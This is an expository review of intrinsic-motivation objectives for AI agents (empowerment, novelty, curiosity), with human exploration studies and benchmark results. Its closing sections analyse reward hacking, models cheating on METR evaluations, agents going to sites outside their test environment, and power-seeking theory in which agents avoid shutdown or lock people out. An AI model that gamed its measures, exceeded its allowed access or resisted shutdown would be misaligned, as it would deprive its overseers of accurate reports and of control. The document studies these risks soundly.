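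But survival can't account for everything that matters to people. A person may risk death for a stranger or spend years on a poem that nobody will read. *Transforming Agency* accepts that human goals go beyond biological values, and suggests that a network of habits can also sustain an identity and act to preserve it. This fits human life better, but habits can be trivial or harmful. For example, someone who compulsively checks a lottery machine may also be preserving a network of habits.

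Even researchers close to this tradition disagree about how much survival explains. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) accept that living beings find things meaningful because their existence is precarious. But they think an account of meaning also requires a view of nature as not fully deterministic, which leaves room for subjective influences. A reviewer of the paper agreed that this was necessary but didn't think it was enough. Randomness alone isn't enough, since the random patterns in the noise room mean nothing.

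### Relevance in a large world

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument against formal accounts. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where problems are poorly defined and there may be no limit to the features that could matter. Before it can reason about a problem, it has to work out which features are relevant, a process Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realization. An algorithm works in a small world, where its rules and symbols have already defined every problem.

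Relevance depends on both the organism and its surroundings. A single-celled paramecium and a porpoise both swim in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it. It has to drill its way through, while the porpoise benefits from a smooth shape and flippers. A list of water's physical properties wouldn't show which of them matter to either organism.

Jaeger and colleagues then connect relevance to survival. Features are relevant if they help or hinder an organism's goals, and its most basic goal is to stay alive. The organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities in its surroundings keep changing one another. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can completely capture this process, and that only organisms are true agents, whereas any purpose a machine has comes from outside it.

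A strength of this argument is that it explains why measures of information, control and novelty can all miss what matters to an agent. None of these measures includes anything that is good or bad for the agent. An agent rewarded for novelty receives low scores when it finds nothing new, but Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the designer imposed those scores.

### Impossible or unfinished

The case against formalisation depends partly on what an algorithm's small world contains. Jaeger and colleagues maintain that an algorithm can't identify or solve problems unless they are already coded in its rules, "explicitly or implicitly". The rules of Go implicitly contain every opening that AlphaZero found, including some that no person had thought of. If implicit coding doesn't include cases like this, AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim. If it does, a small world can contain discoveries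 that surprise everyone, and the restriction does little to limit open-ended behaviour.

Mutual dependence is also weak evidence that something can't be formalised. Prices and sales in a market affect each other, and economists can still model them together. Jaeger and colleagues have a harder case in mind, where the possible actions and goals also change, so nobody can list them in advance. But a program can also add to its list of actions as it runs, so Jaeger and colleagues would need to show that organisms create possibilities in a way no such program could reproduce.

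Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between simulating a process and being that process. A program could simulate a creature's needs without having any itself, just as a simulation of digestion can be accurate without digesting food. If so, running the right formula might not be enough to make anything matter to a machine. But the formula could still correctly describe what matters to the creature.

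Müller (2013) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that the only sensible symbol grounding problem is how to explain and reproduce the function of meaning and the abilities that go with it. On this view, an agent that consistently recognised what mattered and acted accordingly would have solved the problem. Froese says that his own account will not satisfy people looking for a functional or logical solution, and that there won't be one. Because Müller and Froese disagree about what would count as success, a better-performing machine wouldn't necessarily settle the matter.

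López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, begin to formalise parts of what the enactive approach describes. They agree with it that classical computational theories neglect the body and the origins of meaning, but criticise enactive theories for often being vague about how an agent is organised. They describe an organism as a network of processes that wear out and rebuild one another at different speeds. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable, and it has agency if it can also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. It is open-ended if it can rebuild the measurements, means of action and norms that determine what will keep it viable in future.

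This makes open-endedness more demanding than a search through a fixed set of possibilities. The Ents in Bailey's ecosystem, which could value only what a fixed formula covered, would probably not meet this standard. López-Díaz and Gershenson want their theory to yield experimental tests, and some of their proposed signs of agency apply to artificial systems. Their work suggests that formal methods can contribute something, although it doesn't reduce meaning to a single number.

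*The Problem of Meaning*, a defence of the free-energy principle, takes a similar middle position. The principle describes living things as acting to stay in the states they expect, such as a normal body temperature. The paper argues that the principle can formally model an organism's autonomy and adaptation but needs enactive science to explain meaning. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that similar mathematics can describe pendulums and candles, so fitting the formula can't by itself show that anything matters to a system.

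*Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. If these principles work well, they could show that a program can perform part of the process that Jaeger and colleagues consider beyond algorithms. But the paper treats relevance as specific to a task, so a program that picks out the relevant pages in a legal case doesn't have to decide whether the case is worth bringing.

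Together, these arguments give strong reasons to think that present measures are incomplete, but they don't prove that a better formal description is impossible. That stronger conclusion depends on further claims about what algorithms can't do or what only living things can be.

### Giving an artificial agent something to lose

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents for which things matter. It shares the enactive emphasis on mortality but describes it in reinforcement-learning terms. Polani, who helped devise empowerment, and Lehman, who helped devise novelty search, are co-authors.

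The agent is part of its environment, so events there can change its sensors, its policy or its ability to act. A fall might damage a robot's camera, for instance. The agent also drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. Once in a terminal state, it stays there whatever it does. Christov-Moore and colleagues define the agent's health as its chance of avoiding such states over a given period, and its vulnerability as the extent to which changes in its surroundings can reduce that chance.

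The agent has a homeostatic drive, which means that it acts to stay within the limits it needs to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that maximising empowerment over a long period will help it do this. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, such as when an agent has touched lava in the block world. An agent that acts to keep its options open should therefore avoid both death and damage that would leave it with few ways to recover.

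The argument for care starts with how other agents affect what an artificial agent can do. A person who shares resources with a robot or repairs it when it is damaged gives it more possible futures, so the robot has a reason to protect that person's ability to act. If another agent behaves reliably and coordinates with the robot, the robot may come to treat that agent as part of itself and protect the agent's options along with its own.

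Whether this amounts to care depends on why the agent helps. In the four rooms, the person has no effect on the agent's later options, so a mortal agent would have no reason to press the right button. If the person would recharge its battery in return, the agent would have a reason to help, but only the same reason it would have to look after an automatic charger. Expanding the agent's self to include the person might give it a more lasting concern for them. But this larger self would exclude people who were unpredictable or too weak to help, including many who most need care.

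Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents can compete, and claim only that cooperation often works better when agents depend on one another for a long time. They outline how researchers could study these ideas but report no experiments that test them. It is not yet known whether such agents would learn to care for others or just become better at managing useful partners.

It is also uncertain whether a simulated death would satisfy the enactive requirement. A program can stop when its battery reading reaches zero, but only because its designer wrote that rule, and someone could restore it from a backup. Christov-Moore and colleagues count a state as terminal if the agent can't recover by its own efforts, even if someone else could repair it. Froese sets a stricter condition, that the individual's existence be irreplaceable. A physical robot that had to find energy and repair its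 own body would be a better candidate.

Even if this robot had needs of its own, an account of them would show only what mattered to the robot. Sugar is good for a disease-causing bacterium, but a doctor may have good reason to keep sugar away from it. Similarly, a formula that correctly identified what mattered to the robot and to the person in the help room would not determine whose needs should come first.

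## What the experiments on exploration show

Many of the experiments described so far tested one objective in a world that suited it, such as novelty in the deceptive mazes and control in the block world. To compare objectives fairly, researchers have to test them in the same world, with the same learning method and measure of success.

Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, without any task reward, in 54 environments, including Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and three-dimensional mazes. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set up a benchmark for comparing such methods. An agent first explored without a task, then learnt one of twelve movement tasks from an ordinary reward. The eight methods they tried made progress, but none solved the benchmark.

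### Twenty-four objectives in the same agent

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison since then in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They tested 24 intrinsic objectives in the same kind of agent, which learns a world model (a neural network that predicts the results of its actions). They sorted the objectives into three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction errors, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy objectives reward visits to rarely seen states. Competency objectives, which include empowerment, reward outcomes that the agent can bring about reliably.

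Each agent explored with only its intrinsic reward. Keller and colleagues then trained a separate policy for each task inside the world model, with no further practice in the environment, and compared its score with that of an agent trained on the task from the start.

Curiosity was the strongest family of objectives overall. In 25 movement tasks where the agent sensed its own joints, many objectives matched the task-trained agent after a million steps of exploration. Results were much worse in Craftax, a reimplementation of the Minecraft-like game Crafter, where the agent saw only images. After five million steps, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many entropy and competency methods did no better than random exploration. A simple reward for prediction error did particularly well in Craftax.

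The weak results of competency methods don't show that control is a poor objective, because an agent can only maximise an estimate of control. Keller and colleagues suspect that these methods struggle because mutual information is hard to estimate from images. The methods also did better when the world model didn't have to reconstruct the images, so their ranking depends partly on how the agent represents what it sees.

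The comparison also measures how well exploration prepares an agent for tasks that someone else chose, which in Craftax include waking up and making a stone pickaxe. An objective would get no credit for leading an agent to discover something outside those tasks.

### What players of Little Alchemy look for

People also explore without a task reward, and their choices may show which objective they follow, if any. In the online game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. Players can find 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of possible combinations produce anything.

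*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 players. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements without any outside reward.

The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. A human leads to 83 elements and an alien to only one, so combining life with clay, which makes a human, is more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien. They compared this with a preference for uncertainty, which gives each element the score

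U = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores about 2.1, and one they have used nine times scores about 0.7.

Players don't know in advance what each combination will make, so Brändle and colleagues estimated what players might expect. They trained neural networks on word meanings and part of the game's list of combinations, then used the networks to predict whether a combination would work and what it would produce. A combination had high expected empowerment if it was likely to work and to produce an element with many uses.

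The researchers then compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative available at the time. They used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor predicted the choice, and found a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Players were also more likely to continue after finding elements that led to many others.

Brändle and colleagues conclude that players were driven mostly by empowerment, but some of their other results make this less clear. Players strongly tended to reuse elements they had just used (a weight of 1.76), partly because the game leaves unsuccessful elements in the play area. Wanting a combination to work also overlaps with wanting a useful result. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted people's choices, but with a weight of just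 0.08.

Another experiment used two smaller versions of the game. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures. Tiny Pixels had the same combinations but scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Phrime".

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Weight of empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
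| Weight of uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The preference for empowerment disappeared in the scrambled game, where people couldn't guess what an element might be good for. They relied instead on trying elements they had used less often. Brändle and colleagues paid participants in both versions of the game for finding new elements, so this experiment doesn't show how people would have played the scrambled version for fun.

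Players may also have had particular goals. The researchers point out that a player who wants to make a solar cell will take a different route from one who wants chicken soup, and they leave this explanation for future work. Such goals could account for some of the apparent interest in empowerment. A player who wants to make a ninja needs to make a human first, which looks like seeking empowerment even if the player has no interest in the other 82 elements.

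### Children, adults and agents in the same world

Children may explore differently from adults. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which compares the two groups in Little Alchemy, cites earlier findings that children are more likely to seek out uncertainty.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) studied humans and artificial agents in a modified version of Crafter. They analysed play by 26 children aged at least 8 and 24 adults. Participants watched a video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective and no visible score.

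The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps. The first received a reward for the entropy of the states it visited, the second for reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and the third for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making tools.

Adults did better than both intrinsically motivated agents on all five of the study's exploration scores, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. The agents needed more than 100 times as much experience to reach similar performance. The agent rewarded for achievements did better than the other two agents on most scores, and matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game. People had the advantage of knowing what trees and water are for, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

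Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from everyone's play. Entropy measured the variety of situations a player had met. Empowerment measured how distinguishable the immediate results of their actions were, added up over those situations. Information gain was based on how often they had tried each action in each situation, with repetitions counting for less.

People who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that an exploring agent might benefit from seeking variety at first and control later.

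The result for information gain is only weak evidence against learning as a motive. The measure didn't test whether a player's predictions had improved, and a player could raise it by trying every button in every situation, even though most buttons did nothing. Lidayan and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred tasks where they expected to make progress.

An earlier comparison also favoured entropy. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) reports five sets of correlations between three general objectives and agents' similarity to human players. The correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 for the entropy of what the agent saw, from 0.65 to 0.90 for information gain, and from 0.44 to 0.93 for empowerment. In one set, entropy had a correlation of 0.83 with similarity to human players but only 0.19 with the task reward.

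Across these studies, variety tracks human exploration most consistently. Control also tracks it well when people understand the things they are handling, as in Little Alchemy. Neither clearly tracks it better than learning progress, which these comparisons didn't measure directly in people.

### Whether people maximise these quantities

Exploration could increase entropy and empowerment even if players aren't trying to increase either. In Lidayan and colleagues' study, a player's situation included the contents of their inventory. Making a pickaxe therefore put a player in new situations, which raised their entropy, and let them do new things, which raised their empowerment. This would happen even if the player only wanted a pickaxe.

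In the study, the agent rewarded for achievements ended up with about as much entropy and empowerment as the one rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, although its own reward included neither quantity. The agent trained to maximise entropy had less of it than the other two trained agents. A high level of a quantity is therefore a poor guide to what an agent was trained to maximise, and training an agent to maximise a quantity doesn't guarantee that it will achieve a high level.

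The children's comments while playing suggest that many had more specific aims. They talked to themselves about twice as much as the adults did, and sometimes expressed goals, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who said enough to analyse, those who expressed goals more often also tended to unlock more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is tiny, and Lidayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Talking about goals may have helped the children, or children who were already good at the game may have had more goals to talk about.

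A stronger test would make the objectives conflict. In the four rooms, someone who maximised empowerment would wait in the hub every day, while someone who maximised the entropy of outcomes would spend most days in front of the two screens. Few people seem likely to do either for long. People might instead explore for variety, learn to use the switches and then help the person, without maximising any one quantity throughout.

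### Measuring control in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link or running a command. Standard tests count how many assigned tasks it completes. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) propose also measuring an agent's control over its surroundings, because this measurement doesn't require anyone to write tasks or rewards.

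They estimate effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states when the agent behaves as it normally does. Unlike ordinary empowerment, it leaves out anything the agent could do but never does.

Song and colleagues make the estimate by training neural networks on records of the agent's behaviour. The networks learn to pick out the agent's later observation from among decoys, first using only its current observation and then using its action as well. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to identify, the action had a large influence. In two text-based games simple enough for direct calculation, the estimates for individual states correlated with the calculated values at 0.80 to 0.94.

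The method worked fairly well on realistic websites. In three of four types of web task, models with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Shopping tasks showed no such relationship, perhaps because they were hard for the reasoning about prices they required rather than for navigating the site. When the researchers pooled all the web tasks, the correlation was only 0.39.

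In some cases, the agents had control that was of no use for the task. The model Qwen scored well on empowerment in a copy of the Reddit website but did badly at its tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it went to external sites, including the real Reddit. In a simulated retail customer-service test, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. These messages raised the score because empowerment measures control, and the messages depended on the models' actions.

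Effective empowerment was more informative when an agent had to find a hidden username and password to reach a shop's administration page. It rose sharply when the agent entered valid details but stayed low when they were invalid. Measuring it could help people notice when an agent gains access to something important, even through an action they had not thought to look for.

These agents had assigned goals while the researchers collected the data, and none was trying to maximise empowerment. The study shows that empowerment can help measure ability, but it doesn't show what an agent would do with that ability without an assigned task.

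### Language models without a task

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests this more directly. Its agents had 100 steps to explore each of three text-based worlds, without task instructions. The paper measured exploration by the share of checkpoints they found, which could be important states, key objects or new locations. A separate model then attempted tasks in the same worlds with and without the results of this exploration. This model was the same for every explorer, so the explorers could be compared.

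Open-source models explored little, and poor exploration sometimes made the second model do worse than it did with no exploration. Most models also explored poorly in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game. In both experiments, models that could follow instructions weren't reliably good at exploring without them.

A prompt that sets no task can still suggest what to do. *TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents in a shared simulated world under three conditions. One encourages them to be inventive, another gives only the world's rules, and the default tells them they have "no set goal" but also suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and uncovering hidden mechanics. If agents explore under the default condition, it may be partly because the prompt suggested it.

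*Is this machine playing?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of experiment. One trains an agent with a reward for novelty or learning, and the other observes what an already capable agent does without such a reward. The second kind can reveal a model's habits, but these come from its earlier training. If the model spends its time writing stories, that doesn't show that a drive for novelty would have produced the same behaviour.

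### Games with a hidden winning condition

The best-known recent test of exploration is a set of games by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, without knowing what the keys or cells do. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them in harder ways.

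The foundation is only partly right that an agent must set its own goals because nobody tells it the objective. The standard prompt gives language models the goal of winning a game. A model has to discover what counts as winning, but it doesn't have to decide whether winning is worth the effort or what else it might do.

The score rewards agents for learning quickly. If a person takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is (h/a)², up to a limit slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%. The figure for h comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

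Simple exploration methods did comparatively well at first. The winner of a 2025 preview competition learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes another method, which recorded the states it had visited and searched them systematically. This method did much better than the leading language models of the time.

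Language models have since improved. The best score at the full release in March 2026 was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness is the software that presents the games to every company's models in the same way. The model could keep notes from one turn to the next, and it used them to record its plans and the rules it had worked out.

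A different harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, raised the score to 99.9%. With that harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that an earlier model, which scored 7.8%, had used the Standard harness. Its score should therefore be compared with 62.7%, although news reports often compare it with 99.9%.

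This is strong evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar world efficiently. The designers required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, so blind trial and error would not have been enough. An agent has to find out what its actions do, guess what the designer wanted and revise that guess when it is wrong.

An open-ended agent would also have to find something worth doing after it had won. The games don't test this, because every level ends when the player meets a condition the designer chose. The scoring even penalises further exploration. Suppose an agent can finish a level in 10 actions, the same number as the human baseline, but spends another 10 finding out what an unused object does. Its score falls from 100% to 25%, even if it discovers something interesting. ARC Prize says that the games have closed-ended mechanics and goals, and don't represent the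 open-endedness of the real world.

### From hours of play to longer periods

The human studies cover short periods. Participants in Lidayan and colleagues' study played for at most 20 minutes, and a typical attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Some people played Little Alchemy 2 for much longer, and 16 made more than 10,000 attempts. But only nine found all 720 elements, and after that neither empowerment nor uncertainty could lead them to anything new in the game.

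Artificial agents have had more time than human players. Keller and colleagues gave their agents five million steps in Crafter, which is nearly 12 days of continuous play at the human rate of about five steps a second. Even then, the best agent was only about half as good at the game's tasks as an agent trained on those tasks from the start.

These experiments show that curiosity, variety and control can help an agent get started in an unfamiliar world, and that people often explore in a similar way at first. These trends may not continue. Entropy levelled off within a single session of Crafter, and the information that people gained per game fell as they ran out of easy discoveries. Empowerment was still rising when the session ended, but nobody knows whether it would have kept rising for another month.

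A longer test would need a world that can keep providing new things to learn, and a way to judge discoveries that researchers did not expect. Achievements, checkpoints and game levels are unsuitable because somebody has to list them beforehand. Researchers could instead leave agents running for months and regularly check whether the agents' latest results were still novel and learnable to an outside observer, as Hughes and colleagues' definition requires. They would also have to ask people whether any of the results mattered to them. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation.

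## What goes wrong when a general objective is maximised hard

Most of the agents in these experiments were too weak to do much with a badly chosen objective. A stronger agent finds more ways to raise its score, including some its designers never considered.

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an agent maximises in place of what its designers want. Goodhart's law, which researchers trace to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody starts aiming for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective, and a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonuses instead of following the course. In some experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while,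 and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Strong models still exploit the measures used to test them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Cheating was common enough to change the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider these figures robust.

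The specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective whose maximisation produces the behaviour the designer intends. General objectives have this problem too, even though they don't describe a task and so can't describe one wrongly. If the designer wants an agent that does something worthwhile, then control, novelty and learning are proxies for that goal.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

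Skalse and colleagues ask when raising a proxy could ever make things worse. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each reward. In other words, one reward prefers π′ and the other prefers π. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher reward to a result that the owner thinks is worse. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic alone than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the latter.

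This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but the result is much stricter when policies can involve chance. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and Markov rewards. It applies to the set of all stationary policies, which choose each action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, then either they rank all the policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

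A proxy can rank outcomes correctly and still lead to the wrong choice when chance is involved. Suppose a robot has to choose one of three jobs, which are worth 0, 2 and 10 to its owner. Their proxy scores are 0, 8 and 10, so the ranking is correct. But the robot can also toss a coin between the worst job and the best, which averages 5 on both scales. The owner prefers the coin toss to the middle job, by 5 to 2, while the middle job has the higher proxy score, by 8 to 5. All such disagreements disappear only if the gaps between the proxy scores are in the same proportions as the gaps between the owner's values.

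The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does help, because every reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies lead to different patterns of states and actions.

The theorem applies fairly directly to control, since a designer can calculate the empowerment of each state and use it as a reward. In the four rooms, an agent maximising this reward would wait in the hub instead of helping the person, even though helping would score higher on the person's own reward. The theorem covers novelty and learning only if the state includes the agent's memory and the number of possible memories is finite.

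A hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts disagreements between the proxy and the true objective over behaviour that an agent would never discover. For example, an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward doesn't account for it.

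*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a more forgiving test. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An agent that entered one of the four rooms at random each day and pressed a random button would help the person on one day in 16. An agent that maximised control would do worse, because it would never help.

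### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also fail when everything it measures is good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, but limited attention and space prevent the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

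Suppose revenue and quality both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. None of them can fall below 0. As the system improves its score, the amounts might change as follows:

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best total | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

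The designers would be pleased at first, since the total rises from 16 to 20, but by the time the system had maximised its proxy, they would be worse off than when they started.

The loss is small here because the omitted quantities stop at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. They assume that people's utility and the resource constraint are continuous functions that increase with every attribute. The proxy is also continuous and increases with the attributes it includes, but omits at least one. The agent pushes the proxy towards its upper limit, or indefinitely if there is no limit.

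Under a condition given by the theorem, maximising any such proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level u or less, however low u is, if an attribute the proxy omits can fall below some level B. The level B depends on u, the proxy and the omitted attribute. This result holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u is compact. Here, compact means closed and bounded, so no attribute can grow or shrink for ever while the state stays within the resource limit and utility stays at u or above.

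One way to meet the condition is through diminishing returns, where each further gain matters less or takes more resources to achieve. The conclusion holds whichever learning algorithm the agent uses, but it requires scarcity. It would fail if the agent could keep raising its proxy for ever without taking anything from the omitted attributes.

### What each objective leaves out

People value control, novelty and knowledge, so each could be an attribute in this model. An agent that maximises only one of them has no reason to preserve the others.

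An agent can gain control over a shared world by taking it from someone else. Suppose a person occupies the switch room every day and keeps the agent out. From the hub, the agent can then bring about 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 results, or 2 bits. If it could lock that person out, it would regain access to the four switches and have 3 bits. Its objective therefore gives it a reason to lock the person out, even though it would never use the switches.

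Novelty search can produce harmful results as readily as trivial ones. A laboratory robot rewarded for making compounds unlike any before would earn the same reward for a new poison as for an equally unusual new medicine. Comparing compounds by their medical effects would not solve this, because the robot would still be rewarded for a compound that injures people in a new way.

A reward for learning doesn't account for the harm that learning can do to other people. In the help room, the agent presses the wrong button 1.5 times on average before it knows which one helps the person. If each wrong button gave the person an electric shock instead of doing nothing, the agent would still gain 2 bits and have the same reason to experiment. Csaky's objective subtracts only the agent's own costs.

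Adding the three objectives together would make the agent more versatile but no more considerate, because the combined objective still wouldn't penalise the shock.

### Whether usefulness makes control a safer proxy

Defenders of control can fairly reply that a designer who writes a task reward has to anticipate everything that matters. If the designer forgets to mention a vase, the robot may break it. Control is useful for almost any goal, so a designer who rewards it can get sensible behaviour without knowing the details. The block-world agents that built bridges and avoided lava support this, as does the taxi whose empowerment peaked at the passenger and the destination.

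*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also suggests that a robot crossing a room would usually do better not to break a vase straight away, whatever its reward, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. An agent that preserves its options may therefore avoid irreversible mistakes that nobody thought to forbid.

But being useful for every goal is different from achieving any of them. An agent that wanted a particular outcome in the four rooms would use the hub and then leave it, whereas one that maximises control stays there. Similarly, someone saving for a house eventually has a reason to stop saving, unlike someone who only wants the largest possible balance.

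Controlling the switch room would help the agent with many goals, but it would leave the person locked out with fewer options. The designer of a general objective still has to decide whose options count, what the sensors register and how far ahead the agent looks. Such an objective therefore avoids some mistakes in describing a task, but it moves much of the specification problem into these choices. The reply is a better argument for preserving options while pursuing another goal than for making control the only objective.

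### Power as a means and as an end

A well-known worry about AI also rests on the usefulness of control. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this worry as the idea of instrumental convergence. Staying in operation is one instrumentally convergent goal, because an agent that has to fetch coffee and one that has to prove a theorem would both fail if somebody switched them off.

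Turner and colleagues gave this a mathematical form. They measure an agent's power in state s by how well it could do, on average, across many possible rewards:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions, V*(s) is the best return available from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

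Suppose an agent must choose between permanent shutdown and entering an area with three rooms, where it can settle in whichever room it prefers. Each of the four endings has a random reward between 0 and 1. On average, shutdown has a reward of 0.5 and the best of the three rooms has a reward of 0.75. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should choose the rooms three times in four.

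The theorems don't require random rewards. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean most rearrangements of any given reward function. If one ending is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, there are four ways to assign the rewards, and going right is best in three of them.

Their main theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and an agent that can see which state it is in and follows a policy that maximises its long-run average reward. The larger set of long-run outcomes must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger. Neither set may share states with any other outcome that could be uniquely best. Under these conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. A related theorem covers every discount rate, but it requires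 a closer match between what the agent can do after each action.

The theorem implies that most rewards favour avoiding shutdown if shutdown is a single permanent state and the agent could settle in several others. But the theorem concerns where the agent ends up, and gaining power along the way can be suboptimal. In one small environment with random rewards, one action led to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action was best only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, partly because learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the results to many decision-makers that don't choose optimally.

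Designers don't choose rewards at random, so a tendency that holds across most rewards may not hold for the ones they use. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the broader objection that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

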